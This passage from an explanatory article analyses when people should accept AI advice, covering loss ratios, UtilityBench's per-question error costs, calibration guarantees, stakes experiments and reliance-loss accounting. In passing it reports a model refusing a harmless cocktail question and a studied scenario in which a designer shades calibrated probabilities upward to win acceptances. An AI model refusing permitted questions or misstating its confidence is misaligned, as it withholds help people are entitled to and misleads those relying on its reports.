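| Baking time | 1 | 1 | 50% | Accept | 0.8 |
| No specialist needed | 4 | 1 | 80% | Accept | 0.5 |
| Drug dose | 50 | 1 | 98% | Reject | 4.1 |
| Leave the building, gas leak | 1 | 100 | 1% | Accept | 89.9 |

No single level of trust in the system suits all four. If a designer worried about doses adds a warning to every answer that lowers the user's belief to 40%, the user will look up the dose but will also reject the baking time and the advice about the specialist. A warning that appears only beside doses avoids this. Averaging the losses doesn't work either. If half the questions are about baking and half about doses, the average losses are 25.5 for over-reliance and 1 for under-reliance. The resulting threshold is 96%,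 which would lead a user to reject every baking time. An evaluator should score each case with its own losses and then add up the regrets.

"High stakes" can mean that one error is much worse than the other, or that both errors are serious. The ratio of the losses determines how sure the user should be before accepting the advice, and their size determines how much effort the decision deserves. A case with losses of 400 and 100 has the same threshold as the referral, where the losses are 4 and 1, but a mistake in it counts 100 times as much. A blood test that is too expensive for the referral may be well worth running in the 400 and 100 case.

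### Pricing 15,000 questions one at a time

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) estimates a separate cost of error for each of 15,000 test questions. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing test sets in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, whose questions cannot be answered from the information given, so the right response is to refuse or point out what is missing.

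To get the costs, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time. The models picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. This method, best-worst scaling, avoids rating harm on an absolute scale. At least two models judged each of the 18,750 groups of four, and the researchers brought in others when the judges disagreed. A statistical model then turned the choices into one cost per question, scaled to a median of 2. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.74 with a mean of 5.12, so the most serious questions account for a large part of the total.

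A model that answers correctly earns 1, and one that answers wrongly loses L, the cost of that question. Refusing a question that has no answer also earns 1. Refusing one that does have an answer loses C, because the user may have to go to customer support or some other source for help. Lei and colleagues set C at 2. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average and refusing is worth −C, so the model should answer when

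p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

This formula is the acceptance threshold Co / (Co + Cu) with Co = L − C and Cu = 1 + C. A wrong answer is L − C worse than a refusal, and a refusal is 1 + C worse than a right answer.

A question about when a piece of evidence is hearsay has an error penalty of 4.77. The threshold for answering is 2.77/5.77, or 48%, so a model with even odds of being right should answer. Another question, about how to treat a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, has a penalty of 14.56. An answerable question with that penalty would have a threshold of 12.56/15.56, or 81%, almost the same as in the referral. At or below the median penalty of 2, the threshold is zero or less, so the model should guess however unsure it is.

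The tremor question is actually one of those without an answer, because it doesn't give a diagnosis. A model can't always tell, so it has to allow for the possibility. If a is the probability that the question has an answer, and p is the model's chance of getting it right if it does, the same comparison gives

p ≥ 1/a − (1 + C) / (1 + L)

If there is a 10% chance that the tremor question has no answer, the threshold rises from 81% to 92%. For a question of median cost, the same chance raises the threshold from 0% to 11%.

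### More accurate models did not reliably score higher

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. They turned step-by-step reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, and told the models to refuse when unsure. To compute their overall score, UtilityAUC, they rank a model's responses by its confidence in them. They then measure the average utility as they keep more and more responses, starting from the top, and replace the rest with refusals. A score of 1 is the best result possible on those questions and 0 is the worst. In the main comparison, the only sign of confidence was whether the model answered or refused.

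| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

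GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of the 20 models but ranked 14th. It recommended a drug for the woman with the tremor, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused. Gemini also refused to say what kind of drink a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade are, although the question described both as cocktails. Sol did better in subject areas where errors do little harm, and Gemini's caution helped more where they do serious harm.

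Turning on reasoning had mixed effects on the score. It raised the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 from 60.5% to 73.7%, but the model also refused far fewer of the unanswerable questions, and its score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same model family as Sol, had a similar rise in accuracy and drop in refusals, but its score rose from 0.699 to 0.732.

The gap between accuracy and utility comes partly from the benchmark's design. Half the questions have no answer, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary use. At the mean cost, answering one of these questions instead of refusing loses about 6.1 units, while solving an extra answerable question instead of refusing it gains only 3. A set with fewer unanswerable questions would favour Sol, as would a larger penalty for refusals. The ranking of the models barely changed for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but changed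 noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16. A service whose users have no other source of help might reasonably choose a value that high.

### How far judged severity can stand in for harm

The benchmark's harm estimates are opinions, mostly from language models. As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking. Lei and colleagues then shuffled the models' estimates among questions from the same source 9,999 times. No shuffle matched the students' ranking as well as the original estimates did, so the agreement doesn't come only from both groups ranking medicine above trivia. The models can therefore rank errors by severity, at least as graduate students judge it.

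The order of the costs is much more reliable than their size. In the statistical model behind them, a cost ratio of 4 to 1 between two questions means that judges comparing the two directly would pick the first as more serious about four times out of five. The ratio therefore measures how consistently the judges agree. Nearly everyone would say that losing a leg is worse than breaking one and that breaking one is worse than bruising it, so both ratios would be very large, although the gaps between the harms are very different. The benchmark's costs span a range of about 1,500 to 1, and the real range between a wasted minute and a death is surely wider.

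The median of 2 is also a choice, which Lei and colleagues base on the two-to-one weighting of losses over gains in prospect theory. A median of 4 would double every cost and raise the threshold for the hearsay question from 48% to 72%. For an answerable question as costly as the tremor question, the threshold would rise from 81% to 90%.

Each question also has a single loss for all wrong answers, so a dose a tenth too high would lose as much as one ten times too high. The judges assumed that somebody relies on the answer, but many people will check it, already know better or never act on it. If only one reader in five acted on a wrong answer to the tremor question, the expected loss from that answer would be about 2.9 instead of 14.56, and the threshold about 23% instead of 81%. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on what the user knows, what alternatives they have and whether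 anyone can correct the error in time, none of which a benchmark can specify. Judged severity is good enough for prioritizing errors and comparing models, but a clinic shouldn't use it to set its acceptance threshold.

### Asking about the stakes or guessing them

A system could ask people what they need the answer for. Suppose that advice is 90% reliable and that half the people asking are curious, so accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice each carry a loss of 1. The other half will act on the answer in a way that makes a wrong one very harmful, so their losses are 19 and 1, and they should accept only advice that is at least 95% reliable. The average loss is 1.0 if everyone accepts the advice and 0.9 if everyone rejects it. If the system asks, it can advise the curious to accept and the others to reject, which lowers the average loss to 0.5. Asking is therefore worthwhile if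 the interruption adds a loss of less than 0.4 per person. If only one person in a hundred had the higher stakes, asking would reduce the average loss by only 0.01, which would rarely justify the interruption.

Users' answers about the stakes won't always be reliable. A patient may not know that a symptom is serious, and people who learn that "I'm going to act on this" leads to more refusals will start saying they are just curious.

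The other possibility is to infer the stakes from the question. Lei and colleagues tried this by telling four models to consider the real-world consequences of an error before deciding whether to answer, and compared this with simply telling them to refuse when unsure.

| Model | No extra instruction | Refuse if unsure | Consider the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
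| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Only DeepSeek's model did better when it considered the consequences than when it followed the simple instruction. This is a little surprising, since language models did well as judges of severity. But the judges compared four questions and the researchers pooled several models' answers, while here each model assessed one question by itself. Each model also had to turn its assessment into a decision, so the result doesn't show whether the assessment or the decision went wrong.

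Some of the information needed to judge the stakes is missing from the question. For example, a nurse, a novelist and a worried parent might ask about a dose in the same words.

### Probabilities for users with unknown costs

A system that doesn't know the stakes can report how likely its advice is to be right and leave each user to apply their own threshold. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, work out what the probabilities must be like for this to be safe. They compare a user who acts on each probability with one who ignores the system and always acts on the average success rate. The difference between their total losses is the user's regret in this setting. (Elsewhere, regret compares a choice with the best one available.)

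A good score on one measure isn't enough. Their example, adapted to advice, is a system whose advice is right half the time. The system gives each piece of advice either a 100% or a 0% probability of being right. Advice rated 100% is right 80% of the time, and advice rated 0% is wrong 80% of the time. The system's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%, but whether users should act on its probabilities depends on their costs.

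| Cost ratio | Average loss when acting on the system's probabilities | Average loss when always assuming 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At stakes of 9 to 1, acting on the probabilities doubles the loss, because one time in ten the user accepts wrong advice that the system had called certain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other bounded proper score solves the problem, because for any such score, some forecaster scores as well as always predicting the average success rate and still leaves some user worse off.

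Calibration does give a guarantee. For the simple cost table it is easy to derive. A wrong probability changes the choice only at thresholds between it and the true reliability, so the regret can never exceed

(Co + Cu) × the gap between stated and true probability

In the referral, a probability that is 5 points off can add at most 0.25 units of loss per patient. The same limit applies to every user whose losses from the two kinds of error add up to 5, whatever their ratio. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of possible actions. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the user's total regret is at most four times the total calibration error. That error is the sum, over all stated probabilities, of the gap between the probability and how often the advice was right when the system gave it, multiplied by the number of times the system gave it. Feng and Tang's *Persuasive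 Calibration* (2025) describes this result as well established and cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Wu, among others, as showing it.

Perfect calibration isn't necessary, though. Suppose half the advice is right, and the system's probabilities are all different but within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, such as 50.01% and 49.98%. Each probability appears only once, so its observed accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and the measured calibration error is very large. But no user would act very differently on 50.01% than on 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration, which measures the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs would have. An evaluator can estimate it by checking one threshold at a time, since the worst result over suitably scaled single-threshold scores is always at least half the largest regret.

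U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration when cases arrive one after another in an unpredictable order. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose total error grows with the square root of the number of cases, while the error of the best calibration method they cite grows with the two-thirds power. Over 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, these errors are about 100 and 464.

These guarantees don't require resolution, so a system that gives 85% for every patient meets them if 85% of its advice is right. The user also has to act sensibly on the numbers, which people often don't. The theorem also assumes that a user's loss from each kind of error stays the same from case to case. Suppose a system gives 90% for everyone, but it is right for 95% of stable patients and 70% of frail ones, and one patient in five is frail. It is calibrated overall. If the loss from a missed illness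 is 8 units for a frail patient instead of 4, the threshold for frail patients is 89%, so the clinician accepts the advice for them too. The regret is 1.7 units for each frail patient. Calibration protects high-stakes cases only if it holds separately among them.

A designer who knows which thresholds matter can accept less accurate probabilities. If every user has a threshold of 50%, 80% or 98%, the system's probabilities only need to be on the right side of those three numbers, and the difference between 85% and 95% changes nobody's choice. But if a new user has a threshold of 90%, the probabilities might be on the wrong side of it.

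Even a small tolerance for calibration error can benefit an AI's designer at the user's expense. Feng and Tang study a designer whose interests differ from the user's and who is allowed a limited amount of calibration error. A vendor paid for each acceptance could label advice that is 77% reliable as 81%, which moves it over the clinic's threshold and raises the clinic's expected loss by 0.15 units each time. If this affected one case in ten, the average calibration error would be only 0.4 percentage points.

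### Whether people adjust to the stakes by themselves

Reporting probabilities is useful only if people become more careful as the stakes rise. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. The system was wrong about roughly half the reviews. In the first experiment, 40 of the 85 participants received a flat payment. For each mistake, the other 45 could lose 80 cents from a $2 bonus on eight "high stakes" reviews and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on eight "low stakes" ones.

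On the high-stakes reviews, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice more often than those on flat pay (p = 0.008). High stakes made participants no better or worse at resisting wrong advice. On the low-stakes reviews, participants resisted wrong advice less often than the flat-pay group (p = 0.013). The improvement under high stakes is less under-reliance by Haduong and Smith's formula, which counts only cases where the advice was right, although they describe it as less over-reliance. The effects were tiny, at 0.023 and −0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy was 48% with flat pay and 49% with the bonus, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, the system also highlighted the words that influenced its prediction. High stakes no longer produced a significant improvement, and participants facing low stakes again followed wrong advice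 more often than those on flat pay.

Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, found that participants in the high-stakes condition took longer to decide but showed lower levels of healthy distrust, meaning they were less ready to doubt the system when it was wrong.

Neither study found that raising the stakes made people better than an ordinary group at resisting wrong advice, possibly because people who feel under pressure and doubt their own judgement look for something to rely on. But Haduong and Smith's study is small, and they discarded about three-quarters of the responses for failed attention checks and similar problems. Their stakes were also weaker than they look, because three mistakes used up the whole $2 bonus and most people guessing on eight reviews would make at least three.

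A larger problem is that the bonus scheme didn't change the cost ratio. Participants lost the same amount for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice, so their threshold should have been 50% in every group. The experiment tested whether larger costs make people try harder, not whether people demand more certainty when accepting wrong advice becomes the worse mistake. The experiment by Efferson and colleagues, in which people made fewer high-stakes errors, is better evidence on that question, though it did not involve AI advice. A direct test would charge one group 80 cents for accepting wrong advice and 20 cents for rejecting right advice, reverse the charges for another group, and compare how often each accepts.

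### Rare and catastrophic errors

Case-by-case pricing makes the average cost hard to estimate when a few cases have enormous costs. Suppose that ordinary mistakes cost a clinic an average of 0.4 units per patient, and that the system's advice leads to a death in one of every 10,000 patients, which the clinic prices at 5,000 units. The deaths add 0.5 units per patient, so the true average is 0.9. An evaluator who tests the system on 2,000 patients has an 82% chance of seeing no deaths and measuring about 0.4. With one death, the measured average jumps to 2.9. The evaluator's estimate will almost never be close to 0.9, and bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take about 250,000 patients.

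A test with no deaths is only weak reassurance. If nobody dies among 2,000 patients, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3 in 2,000, and at that rate deaths would add 7.5 units of loss per patient.

Ignoring the costs is worse. Lei and colleagues prove that a system that ranks its answers only by how likely they are to be right can lose an unlimited amount as the cost of a single error grows. For example, it would prefer an answer that is 99% likely to be right but would cost 1,000 if wrong to one that is 90% likely to be right and would cost 1 if wrong. In their units, the first answer is worth about −9 and the second is worth 0.8.

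When many people rely on the same AI system, they can all make the same mistake at once, which is less common with human advisers. If 1,000 doctors each see a similar patient and each independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous mistake, about ten patients will suffer, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If all 1,000 rely on one system that has a 1% chance of getting that kind of patient wrong, there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that 1,000 people do. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, so an average loss treats them as equal, but the second is worse if the local hospitals can treat only 50 emergencies at once, because the later victims will suffer more than the first ones. A loss table for one user can't express this. With a shared system, a single correction fixes the mistake for everyone, provided that somebody notices it. Shared mistakes also make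 testing harder, since 1,000 similar test cases may amount to little more than one independent observation.

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. If the clinic caps the loss from a death at 100 units, the average becomes far more stable. But a system that caused twice as many deaths would then look only 0.01 units per patient worse, when the real difference is 0.5, and a small improvement in ordinary referrals would offset it. A limited loss scale acts as a cap, even if unintentionally. In UtilityBench, the loss from any error is at most about 105. The guarantees for calibrated probabilities also depend on limited stakes, because a user's maximum loss from a given error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the user's stakes.

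The clinic could instead take deaths out of the average and set a separate limit, such as one death per 100,000 patients. It would then not have to choose a penalty for a death, but it would still face the trade-off. Lei and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on refusals is equivalent to a certain penalty for each one, equal to the value of allowing one more. A limit on deaths works the same way, so it implies a penalty per death that depends on how hard the limit is to meet. The clinic can calculate that penalty and check whether it looks reasonable.

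Showing that the system meets such a limit would take about 300,000 patients without a death. The clinic can do it with far fewer if it can recognise the dangerous cases beforehand. If 1% of patients have symptoms that could lead to a fatal mistake, the limit amounts to one death per 1,000 such patients, and about 3,000 of them without a death would be enough. The clinic can safely choose test cases by their symptoms, but choosing them by outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. This approach does not cover fatal mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

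Tail measures are a third option. Conditional value at risk, which is common in finance, is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose two systems each advise on 10,000 patients. With system A, clinicians make 1,000 mistakes, each with a loss of 4 units. With system B, they make 200 such mistakes and one with a loss of 3,000 units.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
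| Average over all patients | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 4.0 | 34.0 |

System B is slightly better on average but much worse in the worst 1% of cases. If the measure covers the worst 10% instead, B is preferred again, so choosing the percentage is as much a value judgement as choosing the loss assigned to a death. A tail measure used alone also rewards excessive caution. A clinician who ignored the system and referred everyone would never lose more than 1 unit on a patient, and would do better than both systems in the worst 1% of cases but far worse on average.

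## Measuring the loss from what users did

To calculate the loss from real behaviour, an evaluator needs five things for each case: the user's own answer before seeing the advice, the advice, the user's final answer, the correct answer and the table of losses. In the referral example, these are the clinician's first opinion, the system's recommendation, whether the patient went to a specialist, whether the patient needed one, and the losses of 4 and 1. Studies and clinics often lack the first opinion or the correct answer, but an evaluator can still estimate part of the loss.

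### When the first answer or the truth is missing

The answers users give before seeing advice show whether the advice changed a decision or only matched it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation for or against cash bail. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

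If an evaluator doesn't have users' answers from before they saw the advice, they can still calculate the loss from the final decisions and compare it between people who saw the advice and people who did not. They can also substitute another group's unaided answers to the same cases, although these show what people typically think rather than what a particular user thought.

The decision often prevents evaluators from observing the outcome they need to calculate the loss. For example, a judge who requires bail never learns what the defendant would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. They prove that if access to the advice is randomized, an evaluator can calculate the difference in loss between decisions made with and without the advice, even though the loss of each group remains unknown.

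Suppose a clinic shows the advice for 1,000 randomly chosen patients and withholds it for another 1,000. The clinic learns whether a patient needed a specialist only if it refers that patient.

| Patients | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, needed a specialist | 100 | 90 |
| Referred, did not need one | 200 | 110 |
| Sent home, need unknown | 700 | 800 |

Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of patients who needed a specialist. The clinicians with advice referred ten fewer of these patients, so they must have sent about ten more of them home, which adds 40 units of loss. They also made 90 fewer needless referrals, which removes 90 units. The advice therefore reduces the loss by about 50 units, but it would increase the loss if a missed referral counted more than nine times as much as a needless one.

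This calculation assumes that the advice affects patients only through the clinician's decision. If clinicians tell patients that the AI found nothing wrong, some patients may ignore later symptoms, and the calculation would not include that harm.

In the bail trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the algorithm alone tended to be less accurate, partly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended. These comparisons use the misclassification rate, which treats needless bail and a missed offense as equally bad. A county that considered a new violent crime far worse than needless bail might rank the options differently.

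### Separating how often people accept from when they accept

With complete data, an evaluator can also find out why users lose more than they need to. Guo and colleagues distinguish accepting advice at the wrong rate from accepting it in the wrong cases. They work with payoffs, but the same method applies to losses.

In an example with 100 patients, the clinicians would refer all of them, but the system advises against it. The advice is right for 90% of the 50 stable patients and 60% of the 50 frail ones. If a missed referral has a loss of 4 and an unnecessary referral has a loss of 1, accepting the advice has an expected loss of 0.4 for a stable patient and 1.6 for a frail one, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.9 and 0.6.

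1. **Reliance level.** This is the share of disagreements in which the user accepts the advice. Cases where the user and the system agree do not count.
2. **Rational baseline.** This is the best result from a single policy for every patient. Always accepting loses 100 units and always rejecting loses 75, so the baseline is 75.
3. **Rational benchmark.** This is the best result from using the available information in each case. Accepting for stable patients and rejecting for frail ones loses 20 + 30 = 50 units. The benchmark's reliance level, 50%, is the appropriate one. The gap of 25 units between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the two sources can save.
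4. **Benchmark at the user's own reliance level.** Here an ideal decision-maker must accept as often as the user did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
5. **The split.** Reliance loss is the difference between the unrestricted benchmark and the restricted one. Discrimination loss is the difference between the restricted benchmark and what the user actually lost. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap from step 3.

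Now compare two clinics that see identical patients.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted for stable patients | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Advice accepted for frail patients | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Reliance level | 60% | 50% |
| Lowest possible loss at that level | 60 | 50 |
| Actual expected loss | 67.5 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 10 (40% of the gap) | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 7.5 (30% of the gap) | 30 (120% of the gap) |

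Clinic B accepts advice exactly as often as it should, yet it does worse than it would have by ignoring the system. Its clinicians need to learn that the advice is much weaker for frail patients. Telling them to trust the system more, or less, in general would not help. Clinic A accepts advice too often, so a general warning might help.

This diagnosis depends on the cost ratio. At 1 to 1, accepting every piece of advice would be best, so Clinic A's 60% would be under-reliance. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark would also be zero, which would make the percentages meaningless. An evaluator should therefore report the losses in units as well.

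The benchmark is harder to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews or medical notes. If an evaluator treats each patient as a unique kind of case, the ideal decision-maker seems to know every outcome, and the benchmark in the example falls from 50 to zero. Guo and colleagues use this overfitted figure as an optimistic bound. For a cautious bound, they group similar cases, estimate the best choice for each group and check the estimate on held-out data.

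### Three experiments, re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, all scored with equal penalties for the two errors. In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of AI help. In every condition they did worse than they would have by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human opinions, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding teams that outperform the AI.

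In the same study, telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, while reliance loss was similar. An accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't by itself show people which advice is bad, but it may help them judge when to trust their own opinion over the system's.

The second experiment, by Bansal and other colleagues in 2021, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers didn't improve results further, and the researchers suspected that the explanations encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this had very little effect on their payoff. Most of the loss came from choosing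 the wrong answers to accept. This is probably the most useful of the three results, because it suggests that explanations should help people recognise particular mistakes instead of adjusting their overall trust.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss among those who answered first. Asking for a first answer seems to change the behaviour being measured, so a study that does this may underestimate the reliance loss in a clinic that shows advice immediately.

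The main analyses used the optimistic bound, which overstates how much people could have gained, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with grouped cases. The framework also assumes that the user picks either their own answer or the system's. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, where teams of trivia players each had two AI teammates, 7.7% of final answers matched neither AI's answer, and some of these may have been new answers, which the framework doesn't allow for. Discrimination loss also combines two errors, misjudging the system's accuracy and misjudging one's own. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) estimates how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from each piece of information that people failed to use. In the example, a patient's frailty would be one such piece.

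### Pricing published reliance rates

Multiplying a published error rate by the loss from each error gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of total loss. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports rates of 3.9% for missed opportunities and 1.7% for misled teams. By this estimate, over-reliance becomes the larger problem when being misled causes more than 2.3 times (3.9/1.7) the loss of a missed opportunity.

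That figure is wrong because the two rates have different denominators. The first is a share of 998 opportunities for help, and the second is a share of 666 cases where the team was initially right. The counts are therefore 39 missed opportunities and 11 misled teams, and the paper's breakdowns by confidence and by agreement between the AI systems give the same totals.

| Cost ratio | Loss from missed advice | Loss from misleading advice | Larger problem |
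|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 39 | 11 | Under-reliance |
| 3 to 1 | 39 | 33 | Under-reliance |
| 4 to 1 | 39 | 44 | Over-reliance |
| 9 to 1 | 39 | 99 | Over-reliance |

The two losses are equal when the ratio is 39/11, or about 3.5 to 1. At 3 to 1, an evaluator who used the rates would target the wrong error.

The counts are small, so the ratio at which the two errors matter equally could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 6.9 to 1. That range assumes every case is independent, but the cases come from only nine teams, so the true range is probably wider. A designer with a ratio of 4 to 1 can't confidently say which error matters more.

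The denominators also don't match the study's other figures. They add up to 1,664, but the study recorded only 1,440 responses, and its figure of 42.8% for correct first answers implies 616 cases, not 666. The text also puts over-reliance above 10% when both AI systems agree on a wrong answer, but the breakdown shows none when the systems agree. The researchers released their data, so anyone relying on the 3.5 should recount the cases first.

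Even accurate rates don't determine the loss for other users. Suppose a more skilled group has the same two rates over 1,000 cases, but is initially right in 800 of them and needs help in the other 200. Wrong advice would mislead the group about 14 times, and it would miss correct advice about 8 times, so over-reliance would be the larger problem even if both errors were weighted equally. Other common measures have the same limitation. Relative AI reliance, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of 22 experiments, is the share of a user's initial mistakes that the user corrects by taking right advice. Converting it into a loss requires knowing how many such mistakes there were.

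### Reporting the loss over a range of cost ratios

An evaluator can avoid depending on one ratio by holding the cost of rejecting right advice at 1, varying the cost of accepting wrong advice, and recalculating the loss. The range should come from the people whose values matter, using methods such as the threshold interviews and deliberation described earlier. The report should also include the loss from always accepting, from always rejecting and from the rational benchmark, because a loss of 67.5 means little without something to compare it with. For the two clinics, the results per 100 disagreements are:

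| Cost ratio | Always accept | Always reject | Clinic A | Clinic B | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 75 | 36 | 47 | 25 |
| 2 to 1 | 50 | 75 | 46.5 | 58 | 40 |
| 4 to 1 | 100 | 75 | 67.5 | 80 | 50 |
| 9 to 1 | 225 | 75 | 120 | 135 | 75 |

Clinic A does better than both fixed policies only at ratios between about 1.8 and 4.7 to 1. Below that range, its clinicians would do better to accept all of the system's advice, and above it they would do better to ignore the system. Clinic B's range is only about 2.6 to 3.5. These figures apply different ratios to the same behaviour, so they don't predict what clinicians would do if the stakes changed. Clinicians who learned that missed illnesses were nine times as bad as needless referrals would presumably accept less advice.

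Each loss also needs an uncertainty interval. Guo and colleagues use bootstrapping, which recalculates the results on many random resamples of the data. Resampling whole users is usually better than resampling single decisions, because one person's decisions resemble each other. The intervals are often wide when one error is weighted much more heavily than the other. At 4 to 1, Clinic A's loss is 7.5 units per 100 disagreements lower than it would be from always rejecting the advice. With 100 disagreements, the margin of error on that difference is about 29 units, and it takes roughly 1,500 disagreements to shrink the margin to 7.5.

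Averages across users can hide opposite mistakes. If one clinician accepts all of the AI's advice and another accepts none, their average reliance level is 50%, which is the appropriate level in the example. Their losses are 100 and 75 units, compared with 50 for the benchmark. An evaluator should report losses separately for groups of users, such as new and experienced clinicians, and for different kinds of cases. In the trivia study, the results depend heavily on whether an AI teammate had agreed with the team's first answer.

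| AI teammates and the team's first answer | Missed correct advice | Misled by wrong advice | Ratio at which the losses tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Conflicted | 19 | 8 | 2.4 to 1 |
| All cases | 39 | 11 | 3.5 to 1 |

At 4 to 1, under-reliance is the larger problem when an AI teammate agreed with the team, and over-reliance is the larger when the AI teammates contradicted it. The 20 missed opportunities in the top row came from only 31 cases, in which one AI had confirmed the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Handling those cases better would remove about half of the under-reliance.

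### Information that users never had

The rational benchmark assumes a user who knows how reliable the advice is in every kind of case, which real users often have no way of knowing. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame a loss on flawed judgment only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only ten of those gave participants that information in at least one condition. Participants also need to know how researchers will score them, since otherwise they have to guess what to aim for.

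In the example, suppose the clinicians know only that the advice is right in 75% of disagreements. The best they can do is reject it every time, for a loss of 75 units, which is the benchmark for that information. Clinic A loses only 67.5 units, so its clinicians must have noticed something about their patients that the 75% figure leaves out. Their loss is still higher than the benchmark for full information.

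Both comparisons are useful if the evaluator keeps them separate. The gap to the full-information benchmark shows how much loss the clinic could avoid by telling clinicians when the advice is weak, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly. The loss is real either way, because a patient sent home with an untreated illness is just as badly off whether or not the clinician could have known.

### Small payments and real stakes

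Many experiments pay participants a few pence or cents per correct answer, and participants may act differently with a patient. In the bonus experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants accepted the AI's advice 50.5% of the time with ordinary payments, 13.0% with the flat bonus for working alone, and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy was similar across the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively.

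Some of that drop in reliance was only apparent, because participants could choose to "solve" an image themselves, copy the answer the AI had already shown them, and collect the bonus. They submitted the AI's answer in this way at a rate of 45% with the flat bonus and 17% with no bonus. An evaluator who recorded only which button people pressed would have counted the copied answers as independent work.

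Hullman and colleagues recommend paying participants by the same rule that the evaluator uses to judge them. Participants who earn the same for every correct answer have a threshold of 50% for accepting advice, if answering alone means choosing the opposite of the advice. If the evaluator then counts accepting wrong advice as a loss of 4 and rejecting correct advice as a loss of 1, participants would incur a regret of 0.5 each time they accepted advice that was 70% reliable, even though the payment rewarded that choice.

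Asking for probabilities partly avoids this problem. Hullman and colleagues note that an evaluator can score beliefs reported under one proper scoring rule under another. The evaluator could then apply any threshold to those beliefs and estimate the loss at each cost ratio. But in the re-arrest experiment, Fogliato and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the probabilities people reported and their yes-or-no predictions, so the estimated losses might be far from the real ones.

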